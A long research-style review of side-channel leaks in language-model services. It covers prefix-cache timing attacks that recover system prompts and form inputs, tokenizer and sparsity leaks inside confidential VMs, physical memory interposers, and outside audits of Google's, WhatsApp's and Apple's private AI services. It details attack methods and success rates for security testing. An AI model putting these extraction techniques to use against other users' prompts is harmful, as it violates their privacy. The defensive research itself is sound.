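**What else the timing revealed.** OpenAI had not disclosed the design of its embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. In some embedding models, every token affects the processing of every other token, so changing the end of a prompt changes the stored results for its beginning, and a prefix cache can't work. OpenAI's model replied faster to prompts that began alike and ended differently. The embedding changed with the ending, so the service wasn't just returning an old answer. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model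 is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token depends only on earlier ones. An observer can learn this with one account, so keeping customers apart doesn't hide it.

The embeddings also differed slightly after a match, by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number, perhaps because the cache stored them less precisely. An observer who knew the usual embedding for a text could often have recognised a match without measuring response times.

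The researchers reported their findings in October 2024 and gave the providers at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, where the audit detected no caching. The paper discloses this and states that Together AI had no influence on the work.

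These audits are cheap. The largest tests of chat models used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each.

### From confirming a guess to recovering a prompt

An observer who can confirm the beginning of a text can try to work out the rest. They send the part they know several times, each time with a different next word, and repeat the process once they find a match. If a form has six blanks with 100 possible answers each, there are a trillion ways to fill it in, but an observer who can check one blank at a time needs at most 600 guesses.

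In practice, each step is difficult. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts from commercial services and failed because they couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched. A single wrong token invalidates everything after it, and the observer's own probes fill the cache. Three other studies had more success on servers that the researchers ran themselves.

Song and colleagues recovered system prompts one token at a time from a local-network server running SGLang, an open-source serving engine. They trained a language model on similar prompts to suggest likely next tokens. To repeat a measurement, they flushed the server's cache and got the victim application to send its system prompt again. They compared each guess with a known miss ten times, which took 20 requests. On average, they needed 5.57 guesses, or about 111 requests, for each token they recovered.

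The researchers tried 200 system prompts and recovered an average of only 11.58 tokens from the best 100, so the reported success rate of 89.0% does not mean they recovered most of the text. Their longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The main obstacle was predicting the next token. They gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses, so a better predictor would recover more.

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested an attack called PromptPeek on SGLang. It uses the order of replies rather than their timing. When several requests were waiting, SGLang first served the one with the longest match in the cache, so an observer could send several candidates together and learn from the order of the replies which one matched. The attack depends on this queueing rule as well as the shared cache. Sun and Xiao report that by version 0.5.16 SGLang handled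 requests in order of arrival by default, which removes this signal.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a medical form on a vLLM server. The observer knew the form's wording and the order of its blanks, which included age, gender, diseases and symptoms. The researchers used existing doctor-patient conversations to learn which answers tend to occur together, so a patient's age and gender, for example, helped them guess the disease. The form also padded the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters, which helped the observer because each field was then long enough to fill whole cache blocks.

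| Attack | What the observer knew | Reported success | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Similar system prompts | 89.0% recovery accuracy, mostly on short openings | About 111 per recovered token |
| Wu and colleagues (PromptPeek) | The template, the user's input or neither | 99% for the input, 98% for the template and 95% with no prior knowledge | 60 for one prompt's gender, age, weight and height; thousands of candidates for some tokens |
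| Zheng and colleagues (InputSnatch) | The form and typical answers | Exact disease 62%; exact symptoms 13.5%; whole input 12.5% | Up to 25,000 under the study's limits of five minutes and 5,000 requests a minute |

The success rates aren't comparable because each study counted success differently. Wu and colleagues' 99%, for instance, includes inputs they only partly recovered. But all three attacks worked by making the next piece of text easier to guess. Forms are therefore the most exposed, and people tend to put their most sensitive details in them.

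Some applications also use a *semantic cache*, which stores whole answers and returns them when a later question has a similar meaning, so an observer doesn't need to guess a question's exact wording. Song and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell that a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of these questions, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. But the five probes gave a false alarm in 15.2% of cases in which the user had asked about the same person with a different illness, so an observer could learn whom a user had asked about and still be wrong about the illness.

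### When is the signal strong enough?

Pennas and colleagues measured how much the reply times for matches and misses overlap under different conditions. Four things made a difference:

- **The length of the match.** Longer matches save more time, so the two groups of reply times separate.
- **The size of the model.** Larger models showed a gap at shorter lengths. With a model of half a billion parameters the difference was negligible.
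- **The load on the server.** As more requests arrived per second, queueing delays hid the difference, until matches and misses looked nearly the same.
- **The hardware.** A model with 7 billion parameters showed a smaller gap on an H100 than on an A100, because the newer processor handles misses faster.

The formula above accounts for three of these. Doubling the processor's speed halves the time saved, but doubling the prompt's length restores it. Faster hardware therefore won't necessarily remove the leak if applications keep lengthening their prompts.

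On the live Fireworks service, Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of a model and how well they could detect a match. This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory result, because a provider may run its larger models on more processors, which would reduce the difference. But a tester shouldn't assume that a small model is safe. The two studies agree about prompt length. Gu and colleagues' detection was fairly stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

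Load is the weakest of the four protections, because an observer can wait until the server is quiet. Pennas and colleagues also measured only the reply to the probe, whereas Sun and Xiao's better rule, which used the requests queued behind the probe, still worked on a moderately busy server.

### Who shares a cache now?

According to the documentation that Sun and Xiao cite, commercial providers mostly keep each cache within one organisation, workspace or account. Fireworks, one of the seven providers that shared a cache between customers in 2024, now restricts sharing and gives timing attacks as the reason.

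According to obormot, the serving engines vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM by default look up stored text by its tokens alone, regardless of who sent it. LMCache, which can pool the caches of several machines, does the same. A company that installs one of these for several departments or customers therefore shares the cache among all of them unless it changes a setting such as vLLM's cache salt.

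A provider also doesn't isolate users who share an account from one another. Many applications send all their users' requests through one account, and so do resellers and relays, which pass requests on to a provider for a fee. The provider treats all these users as one customer and lets them share a cache. Sun and Xiao have observed relays in live use that merge their clients in this way. According to a summary in Promptfoo's vulnerability database, *KeyPooling* found that customers shared a cache in five relay set-ups that its researchers had deliberately pooled.

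Song and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a commercial service by building an application that summarises documents using DeepSeek's model. Their observer, an ordinary user of the application, tried to tell which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded. The observer was right 89% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. DeepSeek kept its own customers apart, but that didn't protect the application's users from each other because they all shared the developer's account.

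This test also produced a clear timing difference at DeepSeek, where Gu and colleagues had found none, probably because its documents were longer, at 12,000 to 24,000 tokens compared with 5,000 in their audit. An observer who knows that a law firm has uploaded a particular company's accounts might learn about a merger before it is announced, even without seeing the firm's question.

The hospital has the same arrangement, since every doctor's question reaches the model service through the hospital's account. Its planned test could show that other customers can't confirm the system prompt and still miss a leak between two doctors. A short question would be hard to confirm because, at 0.045 ms per token, 30 tokens save little more than a millisecond. But if a doctor pastes in a 3,000-token patient record, a colleague who sends the same record could get a response about 135 ms sooner, and so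 learn that someone had recently asked the assistant about that patient. To test for this, the hospital would need two doctors' logins and an invented patient record.

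## What leaks to someone with access to the machine?

A model uses different parts of memory for different words, so someone with access to the machine may not have to guess a text and then check the guess, unlike a customer who shares a prefix cache. Researchers have recovered nearly whole prompts and replies from these differences in memory use. Some of their tests assume only an ordinary program running beside the model, while others assume control of the server or a device soldered into it.

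### A program on the same computer

People run models on their own computers partly to keep their text away from a provider. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program with no special privileges could eavesdrop on a model running on the same computer. The operating system kept the two programs' memory separate, and the spying program never sent the model a request.

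The leak comes from token embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists are the rows of a large table, and the model reads row 5,000 whenever it processes token 5,000, which brings that row into the processor's cache. The spying program can open the same model file and time its own read of row 5,000. A fast read means the model has probably just used that token. The main processor usually handles this step even when a GPU does the rest of the work, so adding a GPU doesn't remove the leak.

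Replies leak too, because each token the model generates goes through the same step. The spying program detects reply tokens in order but prompt tokens out of order, because the model processes the prompt in parallel. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct errors in the recovered reply, and another to put the prompt's words back in order using the reply as a guide. On the llama.cpp engine, the recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and the prompts by 17.3%, measured by the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Most of the prompts' meaning apparently survived, since replies and prompts both scored at least 98% on a rough measure of similarity in meaning.

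The attack works only if the spying program can read the model file or the computer merges identical pages of memory, so a tester can start by checking which programs are allowed to open the file.

A language model can use context to fill gaps in ordinary prose, but not in a random password. *Spill The Beans* (2025) used a similar cache attack on API keys, random strings that programs use as passwords, and recovered as much as 80–90% of a key. The missing characters may still protect the key. A 40-character key of letters and digits has about 15 million possible completions if four characters are missing, and about 200 trillion if eight are. The attacking program also misses more of the model's reads when it watches more of the vocabulary, because rows drop out of the cache before it can check them.

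*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a newer attack on the software that turns tokens back into text. The attack doesn't require shared access to the model's data, but it does use code shared by the attacker's program and the target. Many applications rely on the same few tokenizer libraries, so one attack can work against many of them. The researchers demonstrated it on OpenClaw, a popular agent system that people run on their own machines.

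### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Customers who don't trust a cloud operator can rent a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual computer. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, can't read it. But the hypervisor still manages that memory, decides when the virtual machine runs, and shares the processor's caches with it.

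Suppose a program looks up "HIV" in an encrypted table. The host's operator can't read the entry, but can see that the program used page 812 of its memory. If the operator has run the same program with known words, they may know which entries are on that page.

To find out which page the program uses, a malicious hypervisor marks the pages as unavailable. When the program needs one, the processor stops the virtual machine and tells the hypervisor which page to supply. Moghimi, in *SNPeek*, a set of slides by a Google researcher, lists this and three other things that a host can observe:

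| What the host can observe | Level of detail | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Which memory pages the program uses | 4,096 bytes | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX |
| Which parts of a page it uses, from cache timing | 64 bytes | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX |
| Which encrypted blocks changed | 16 bytes | AMD SEV-SNP; AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the blocks from host software |
| How many instructions and branches the program ran | Down to one instruction | AMD SEV-SNP; AMD plans to block this on Zen 5 |

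The encrypted blocks leak information because AMD's encryption turns the same content at the same address into the same ciphertext. The host can therefore see whether a value has changed, or returned to an earlier one, without knowing what it is. The instruction counts come from performance counters, which processors include so that engineers can tune software. *CounterSEVeillance* found 228 countable events that a malicious hypervisor could read from fully patched AMD systems.

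Intel TDX exposes less to the host because it hides the ciphertext and doesn't let the hypervisor change the page tables directly. But Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *TDXRay* that a legitimate TDX management function lets the host block and unblock pages, which reveals the same page accesses. They combined this with cache timing to record the memory accesses of the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table. They reconstructed each prompt from a single recording, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

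The host first has to find the tokenizer's table in the encrypted memory, which it does using its own prompts, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting tokenizers. The table stays in place until the program restarts, so the host can reuse its location for every later victim until then. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because the main processor splits the prompt into tokens before the GPU starts. The tests used quiet machines with one virtual processor and a fixed clock speed, and a busy service that handles many prompts at once would probably be harder to record.

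Both manufacturers leave the problem to software developers. Intel's April announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), says developers can prevent the attack inside the virtual machine by following Intel's guidance. AMD's May bulletin, *TDXRay* (2026), says the techniques are known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any text, and judged the slowdown acceptable. But standard tokenizers don't work this way, so users get this protection only if the provider has replaced the tokenizer.

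### Searching for leaks with SNPeek

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source framework for finding such leaks. It records all four kinds of trace on a real AMD SEV-SNP host, then trains classifiers to identify which input a program received from the trace it left. Recording slowed one test program from 0.46 ms to 0.56 seconds, about 1,200 times as long. This doesn't matter in a laboratory, but customers of a live service would probably notice the delay.

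The framework defines a successful attacker in two ways. In *pairwise distinguishability*, the attacker knows that a person's input is one of two equally likely values and has to say which. The attacker can also choose everybody else's inputs by creating fake users. The score, called the normalised advantage, is the attacker's improvement over a coin toss, divided by 0.5. It equals the one-shot advantage in a two-world test.

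In *fingerprinting*, there are many possible values, some more likely than others. The attacker has to decide whether the value is in a chosen set of interesting ones and, if so, identify it. The attacker's advantage is the improvement over the best guess without a trace. If 80% of values are uninteresting, an attacker who always answers "uninteresting" is right 80% of the time. An attacker with traces who is right 90% of the time has gained 0.1 out of a possible 0.2, a normalised advantage of 0.5.

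**Private lookups.** The researchers examined code from three projects, none of which was a language model. Google's Project Oak includes a lookup that should hide which record a user requests. The traces showed whether a record existed and could distinguish individual records. The researchers then tested two defences on the same kind of machine. One reads every record on each lookup. The other, from the messaging service Signal, is an *oblivious RAM*, which keeps moving data so that all lookups look alike. The table gives the normalised advantage against each:

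| Defence | Simple classifier, summary statistics of all traces | Neural network, pages only | Neural network, pages and ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every record | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Signal's oblivious RAM | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

With about 600 test traces, 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance. A tester who tried only the simple classifier would therefore have approved the first defence, which the neural network defeated. Signal's code leaked because writing back an item changed the ciphertext unless the item's value was zero. Signal designed the code for an older Intel system that doesn't leak this way, so the result doesn't show a flaw in Signal's service.

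**Counting words.** Google has used code from the TensorFlow Federated project to find new words that many people type on its Gboard keyboard, without revealing anybody's rare words. The program counts the entries, adds random noise to the counts and drops those below a threshold. The researchers gave it nine copies of "normal.com", followed by either a tenth copy or "embarrassing.com". A new entry makes the program do extra work, so the traces differed. On a smaller version of the program, a classifier that only counted page accesses had an advantage of 1.0.

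Padding the list to its maximum size would hide the extra entry but would be very slow. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues instead add a random number of dummy entries, chosen to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much one person's input can change what an observer sees. The limit has two parameters. The probability of any observation can change by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. They prove that the attacker's advantage before scaling is then at most

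(*e*^ε − 1)/4 + δ/2

With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, this is about 0.026, or 0.05 after scaling, and achieving it takes about 200 dummies on average. The defence worked for the stage that adds the noise but failed for the earlier counting stage, where a classifier could still tell the inputs apart by how often the program used each page. The dummies hid one count, and the proof applies only to an attacker who can't see the others.

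In a fingerprinting test with 1,000 popular websites, the attacker was interested in the 301 whose addresses might reveal a user's country or language. The attack could tell without error whether the user's site was one of the 301, and had a normalised advantage of 0.44 in identifying which one it was.

**Custom queries.** The third project was Google's Privacy Sandbox, which let advertisers run their own small programs on protected data. The researchers wrote a malicious program that signalled each byte of a secret by changing one of 256 encrypted blocks. A cooperating host read the byte by watching which block changed. This covert channel carried 497 kilobits per second without errors.

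### When a model skips part of its work

Even with a safe tokenizer, a language model's calculations can reveal the text. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons, and in some models most of them output zero for any given token. An engine can save time by not reading the weights that would only be multiplied by zero. Different tokens produce zeros in different places, so which weights the engine reads depends on the text.

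*SparSEEty* describes an attack on PowerInfer, an engine that takes this shortcut, running inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. An attacker who controls the host tracks which weights the engine reads. Seeing which memory pages it reads is enough, because each neuron's weights fill at least one page. The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights, but no account with the service.

Fifteen yes-or-no observations can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, so 15 well-chosen neurons could in theory identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000. In practice, the attack needed more neurons for some models. With 100 neurons from the first layer, it recovered nearly all the text of prompts and replies from five models, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences match the original. Watching the neurons slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%, which a customer might not notice.

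The attack reconstructs each token by trying the most likely candidates first and stopping at one that fits the observed neurons, so its mistakes can look convincing. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and in another with 30, the month of a visit changed from November to September. Someone reading a medical note recovered this way could trust its general meaning more than its dates.

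The evidence covers a narrow kind of service. The models were small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had to add the shortcut to two of them because those models rarely output exact zeros. Running the whole model on a GPU would defeat the attack. When the work was split so that only the least active half of the neurons ran on the main processor, three models still leaked everything, but the score for a fourth, OPT-6.7b, fell to 0.03. Private fine-tuning, which changes a public model slightly, gave little protection. Four of the five models still scored at least 0.98 when the attacker watched 200 neurons.

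A *mixture-of-experts* model skips whole sub-networks, called experts, by sending each token to only a few of them. *SparSEEty* cites attacks in which one customer's requests made the model drop tokens from another customer's requests in the same batch, or revealed those tokens. These attacks exploit how the model assigns a batch of tokens to experts, so the attacker needs a place in the batch but not control of the host.

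A host that could see which experts a model uses might also learn something about the text. If a model picks two of eight experts in each layer, each layer has only 28 possible choices, far too few to identify a token. Four layers together allow over 600,000 combinations. But the choices in different layers may be related and may depend on earlier words as well as the current one, so that count gives only an upper limit on what the host could learn.

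### Leaks of the model itself

A model's architecture is easier to steal than its weights because a few numbers, such as the number and size of the layers, describe most of it. Among the work that *SparSEEty* cites, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) inferred architectures from shared processor caches, and Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) inferred them from power consumption. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) studied chips for image-recognition networks that also skip zeros, and found that memory traffic revealed the ratio between some of a network's weights and another set of its parameters. Spielman and colleagues recovered parameters from inside a trusted execution environment by watching its memory pages and interrupting it after each instruction.

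These are useful warnings, but a power trace that reveals the number of layers doesn't show that anyone could copy a large language model's weights from a modern GPU. The amount of data is also an obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. A channel as fast as the one in the Privacy Sandbox test would take 2.6 days to send them, and about a year for a model with a trillion parameters. That channel relied on a malicious program inside the protected machine to read the data and send it efficiently. A passive observer without such a program would probably need much longer.

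An attacker doesn't always need a probe to measure power. *PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software-based power attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, though not on AI models. Testers with a probe can use the *t*-test as a preliminary check for leaks.

### Physical access

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker with physical access to a server can do. They built an interposer, a device that sits on the connection between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data. It cost under $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. It worked with DDR5, the memory in current servers. The device could record only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system to move the secret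 onto that channel.

The attack uses the same weakness as the ciphertext traces, since Intel's memory encryption also produces the same ciphertext for the same content at the same address. TDX hides that ciphertext from software but not from a device attached to the memory bus. AMD's newer protection has the same limit, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on a Zen 5 server that supports it.

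The researchers recovered a key from Intel's servers that is used for *attestation*, the process by which a machine proves to a remote customer that it is running the expected software on genuine protected hardware. The key let them sign false proofs for any computer. They also presented another machine's proof for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs as their own, and ran a web interface for a language model with no protection. A customer who checked the proofs would have found nothing wrong. The operator of such a machine could read the prompts directly, without a side channel.

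Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope, and according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. This fits the design, which assumes that the data centre's operator keeps intruders away from the hardware. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some protection to cover a terabyte, and says it can't fix current processors with an update.

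Many services use this hardware so that customers don't have to trust the operator, but customers still have to trust an operator who can solder a device into the server. Since the researchers disclosed the attack, some services have begun to verify that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors. These services restore some protection by choosing which operator to trust.

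### Who can run these tests?

| What the tester observes | Access needed | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor caches while a model runs on a personal computer | An ordinary program on that computer | Anyone, on their own computer |
| Pages, cache lines and ciphertext of a confidential virtual machine | Control of the host software | The provider on a live service; anyone else on their own server, with a copy of the service's software |
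| Neurons that an engine skips | Control of the host and a copy of the weights | The provider; anyone on their own server, for an openly available model |
| Experts in a shared batch | Two test accounts whose requests run together | A customer with permission, though only the provider can make sure that the requests share a batch |
| Power or electromagnetic emissions | A probe, or software on the host that can measure power | The owner of the hardware |
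| Encrypted traffic to memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | The owner of the hardware |

If the hospital moved to a confidential service, it couldn't test the live host, but it might be able to test the software. Such services can publish their software so that customers can rebuild it and check whether it matches the attestation. The hospital could run that software on its own AMD server, send it the HIV and heart failure questions, and use SNPeek to see whether the traces differ.

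A positive result would show that the software leaks on that processor, but not that the provider could target a particular doctor. Some services send requests through an independent gateway, so an operator who monitors only a few machines can't choose whose prompts reach those machines. The hospital can't test the building's physical security from outside, so it would have to ask for evidence of where the servers are and who can open them.

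## What have outside assessments of live services found?

Outside reviewers have found side channels in private AI services from Google and WhatsApp, mainly in the timing and length of messages. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed both services, published no figures for how often an observer would guess correctly, which makes it hard to judge whether a leak is worth fixing.

### Google's Private AI Compute

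Google's Private AI Compute runs AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends private data, such as messages or photos, to Google's servers, and the system is designed to stop even a rogue Google administrator from reading it. Google hired NCC Group to review the system in 2025. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, all remotely. They spent 15 of those days on the public report, leaving 85 for the assessment. They spent a total of 44 days on the relay that hides users' network addresses and several other components.

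The review covered the architecture, the encrypted connections, the relay, the front-end server and the ledger of approved software. It excluded the phone apps and the AMD SEV-SNP platform that protects data on some servers. Without the AMD platform, the review didn't cover the memory-access leaks that a malicious host can exploit, so their absence from the 11 published findings isn't evidence that the service has none.

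The consultants read the front-end server's full source code, but much of their other evidence came from Google. They assessed the relay from documents and walkthroughs. To check that a crash would not save users' data, they watched a screenshare in which Google crashed three programs and showed that none produced a memory dump. They also did a "light-touch" review of more than 370 internal services that the system may contact. They recommended dynamic testing, in which testers run the system to see whether its protections work as designed.

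### How timing could unmask a user

The relay is supposed to prevent anyone at Google from linking a question to the person who asked it. It works roughly like this:

1. The phone proves to an issuance server that it is a genuine device. The server signs a token for it without seeing the token's final form, so it can't recognise the token later.
2. The phone gives the token to a proxy run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The proxy forwards the phone's encrypted traffic to the inference server, where the AI runs, without passing on its network address.
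3. The inference server sends back a value for the new session, and the phone has another token signed for it.

The issuance server can identify the device but doesn't receive its question, which goes to an inference server that can't identify the device. But both servers have access to the time, and each step of the connection narrows the period in which a particular phone's question could have arrived. If only one phone was connecting during that period, Google could tell whose question it was.

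Unusual habits also help identify people. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who regularly uploads large documents. Over time, an insider might notice that large requests reach the inference server shortly after a particular device contacts the issuance server. Someone who always sends two requests at once could stand out in the same way.

NCC Group rated this finding "Low" for exploitability and "Medium" for overall risk. On its scale, a medium risk can be a large-scale breach that is difficult to carry out. The attacker would need privileged access to Google's network and would have to pick one user out of heavy traffic. Even so, Anderson and colleagues call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in principle exploit it and Google would be unlikely to notice. They rated collusion between Google and a proxy company only "Info",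 because although it could unmask any user, both organisations would have to take part.

NCC Group also describes two leaks that it didn't consider serious enough to list as findings. The encrypted connections add no padding, which exposes the length of each request and reply. The timing of a request can also reveal information. If a phone asks for a summary whenever an email or call arrives, an observer who sees the request learns that something has just arrived. NCC Group advises developers to consider countermeasures such as padding if their applications handle especially sensitive requests. This leaves the protection to each application, and padding doesn't hide when a request was sent.

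### Is the crowd large enough?

Google replied that the timing risk is theoretical, because many people use the system at once, which adds "a significant amount of noise". Anderson and colleagues agree that the noise is sufficient to disrupt attempts to match users with queries, but they also call the connection process risky and recommend more anonymisation. They understood that Google was developing a mitigation. The public report contains no measurement that would show whether the noise is enough.

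How much protection the noise gives depends on how many other people connect at the same time. Suppose an insider knows that a question came from one of the phones that connected within a certain window, and picks one of them at random. If other phones connect independently at a steady average rate, and μ is the average number of them in the window, then

chance of a right guess = (1 − *e*^(−μ)) / μ

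With 200 other phones in the window, the insider would be correct about 0.5% of the time. This rises to 10% with ten other phones and 63% with only one. A service could therefore protect its users well at midday but poorly at four in the morning or in a region with few users.

A large crowd may also fail to protect someone who sends several recognisable requests. Suppose a million people use the service and each window contains 200 of them besides the target, so any one of them has a 0.02% chance of being in a given window. If the insider can tell that two requests came from the same person, an average of only 1,000,000 × 0.0002² = 0.04 other people would be in both windows, and the target would usually be the only candidate left. Real users have similar daily routines, so the insider would probably need more than two requests. Google starts a new session for every prompt, partly to prevent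 anyone from linking a user's requests, but an unusual request size could still link them.

Google's claim would therefore be fairly easy to test. The testers would send requests from their own phones at quiet and busy hours, including some very large ones. Google would export the connection times from both servers and the request sizes from the inference server, replacing device identities with random labels and leaving out the content of the requests. An analyst who hadn't seen the testers' schedule would then try to match each request to a phone. If the testers sent 300 requests, an analyst who was right 5% of the time would match about 15, compared with one or two if the crowd always numbered 200.

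The testers should score single requests and linked series separately. If the analyst's success stayed within a small limit agreed beforehand, even with a linked series at the quietest hour, Google could reasonably rely on the crowd. Otherwise Google would need the extra anonymisation, and the testers could repeat the test to see how much that helped. Only Google could host this test, because no outsider can see both servers' records.

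### Two reviews of WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but users can ask a language model on Meta's servers to summarise a long chat. Meta (2025) describes how the phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address, and then checks the protected server's software against a third-party ledger.

Two firms reviewed the service in early 2025, while Meta was still developing it. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review. Its consultants mainly read source code, but also did some testing in development environments (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its main review. Its consultants had full access to the source code and to deployed machines, which they tested with modified hypervisors (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta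 WhatsApp Private Processing*).

Both firms found that the service did not hide the length of its replies. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated this "Informational", below "Low", and explained two ways in which message length could matter:

- The opening message of an encrypted connection lists what the phone's software can do. Its size can hint at the software version, which helps an observer sort users into groups.
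- Someone who had tampered with the model or its instructions could make it signal private information through the length of its summaries. This would be a covert channel.

A malicious member of a group chat might try something similar by writing a message that makes the model produce a summary of a recognisable length.

NCC Group recommended padding messages with a method called Padmé, which it said would make them about 12% larger on average. Meta decided the leak was too small to justify the investment, arguing that an attacker would need a sophisticated attack to learn a minimal amount about "unidentified users". That argument is reasonable if the observer works at Meta and sees only traffic from the relay, but it is weaker if the observer is on the user's Wi-Fi and may know whose phone is sending the messages. Meta also left the Trail of Bits finding about reply length unresolved.

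Bakos Lang and colleagues describe hardware side channels as "essentially an accepted risk" because the service depends on so many complex systems. Trail of Bits' summary page, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists two informational findings on the subject. One was that Meta had not turned on the protected virtual machine's protections against Spectre, a family of attacks that make a processor leak data through its caches. Meta fixed this. The other was that the tokenizer might leak users' text through the cache.

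The tokenizer finding now looks more serious than its rating suggests, because Hornetz and colleagues have since recovered nearly whole prompts from a tokenizer on Intel hardware. WhatsApp uses AMD hardware, which exposes similar traces, so Meta should probably have someone repeat the experiment on its own service.

**Severity ratings.** The two firms often disagreed about the seriousness of what appears to be the same problem:

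| Problem | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can see the length of replies | Informational | Low |
| The phone doesn't check the server's claimed firmware version against AMD's certificate | Low | High |
| The phone can't tell whether the protected machine belongs to Meta | Low | High |
| The signed proof that a piece of software is approved never expires | Medium | Informational |

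NCC Group bases its ratings on both the harm an attack could do and the difficulty of carrying it out. For the firmware check, it rated the impact "High", the exploitability "Low", and the overall risk "Low". Trail of Bits may have given more weight to the harm. In any case, a reader can't compare two services by counting high-severity findings in reports from different firms.

A review can also make a side channel less harmful without removing it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a side channel to steal a server's connection keys. Normally this would expose a single session, but WhatsApp's attestation proof contained nothing to show that it was new. The attacker could have kept the stolen keys and the old proof, set up a fake server, and received messages from every phone that connected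 to it. Meta now includes a random value from the phone in each proof, so an old proof no longer works and a single theft would not give the attacker lasting access, even if the side channel still exists.

### Opening the service to researchers

Apple takes a more open-ended approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too complex for a phone or laptop. The service ran entirely on Apple's own chips when it launched in 2024. In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would extend the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple promises to publish all the software in executable form, provide public research tools, and, through its bug bounty, give researchers access to live machines in a research mode.

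Apple also states that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing" to stop attacks from outside the protected virtual machine, including side-channel attacks. It treats the host's software as part of the system that users have to trust, along with the firmware and the applications, so the same rules on publication and privileged access apply to all of it. This is a sensible answer to attacks in which a malicious hypervisor monitors a program's memory. An operator who installed such a hypervisor would have to get Apple devices to trust it, and Apple says they will only trust software it has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware, which should make it harder to introduce a compromised machine unnoticed.

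These measures restrict who can use a hardware side channel, but don't necessarily remove the leak. They also don't hide packet sizes from someone on the user's Wi-Fi. Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview period and to publish details of the research programme later in the year, so the announcement is better evidence of the design than of how the finished service performs.

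If research mode lets outsiders record enough detail, they could run a two-world test on it with their own prompts. That would be a big improvement on 2025, when auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify its software. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Hess and colleagues similarly urged Meta to release tools that would let researchers run WhatsApp's protected software on rented cloud machines. Meta planned to publish images of that software, but researchers couldn't rebuild them from public source code. It planned to show the model and its system prompts only to parties that signed a confidentiality agreement.

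### What would a bounty pay for?

Google has promised to extend its Vulnerability Rewards Program to Private AI Compute, and Meta has a research programme that covers WhatsApp's service. Neither Google in its promise nor Apple in its announcement specified whether a side channel would earn a reward. Cloudflare accepted the token-length leak through its bounty programme, but Meta called a similar leak minimal when NCC Group reported it.

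Before starting work, a researcher should ask whether the programme covers the position from which they plan to observe the system, and what it accepts as proof. The provider may dismiss a report about a malicious host if, like AMD, it treats such attacks as outside its threat model. A side-channel test usually produces a rate of correct guesses, but a programme designed for ordinary software flaws may call for a recovered password or message. Timing tests can also require thousands of requests, which could exceed a programme's limits on automated traffic.

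### What each form can miss

NCC Group and Trail of Bits could both read unpublished code and question the engineers. This access is how NCC Group learned about the timing problem in Google's relay, which an outsider would have struggled to find. But the client negotiates the scope and pays for the work, and the reviewers must stop when time runs out. Trail of Bits assumed that a Meta insider with physical access to the machines might attack the system, but did not analyze physical side channels. According to both WhatsApp reports, the software was still changing, so the reviewers may not have examined the version that users received.

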